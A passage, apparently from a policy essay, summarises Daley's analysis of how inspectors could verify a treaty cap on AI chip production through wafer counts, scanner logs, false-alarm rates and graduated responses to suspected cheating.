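| 10% | 10,000 | 360,000 | 3,040 wafers |

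Estimates from machine use could not meet any of these standards. Even if only two scanners printed AI chips, a five-point error on each would give a combined error of about 5,000 wafers. A count of logged wafers could plausibly meet the 5% standard if the log was complete.

The time available for detection depends on how the state cheats. One scanner could make all the exposures for 5,000 hidden wafers in about 33 days of normal running. The wafers would still need months of other processing, so inspectors who checked the fab every month would have several chances to find them before anyone could use the chips. An open breakout would leave much less time. With 50 EUV scanners, a state that left the agreement could print a full year's quota in 13 days, although it would also wait months for finished chips.

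Daley argues that detecting a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. For a chip cap, the equivalent deadline for detection is probably the day the surplus chips start running in a data centre. After that, the owner could disperse them or use them for years.

False alarms would be common if the parties copied the 5% rate without thinking about how often they checked. With one test a month on each side, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 71%:

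1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 0.71

If inspectors cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per test, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 2% a year. But the smallest excess they could reliably detect would rise from 3.29 to 4.74 times the error in the count. To keep the 5% margin, they would need a count accurate to about 1,060 wafers instead of 1,520.

The agreement should therefore treat an alarm first as a reason to check again, and only later as an accusation. Inspectors could first recount the wafers and compare the machine logs with the mask and portal records. If the gap remained, they could visit at short notice, and a joint commission could then ask the state to explain. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of access to the other side's market. He also wants the parties to test the monitoring system together against cheating methods agreed in advance,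 before they negotiate, and to publish the range of uncertainty.

Joint tests would leave a political problem. A smaller margin requires better access, which reveals more about the owner's yields, customers and military orders. Daley expects governments to respond by restricting what inspectors see. That would increase the uncertainty and give opponents of the agreement a reason to demand a stricter standard. He proposes that the equipment report only what the agreement requires, and that the inspected side be able to check what the equipment has recorded. In our example, a scanner log could show inspectors the number of AI wafers without revealing the figures for phone chips. Someone would still have to verify that each wafer was logged in the right category.
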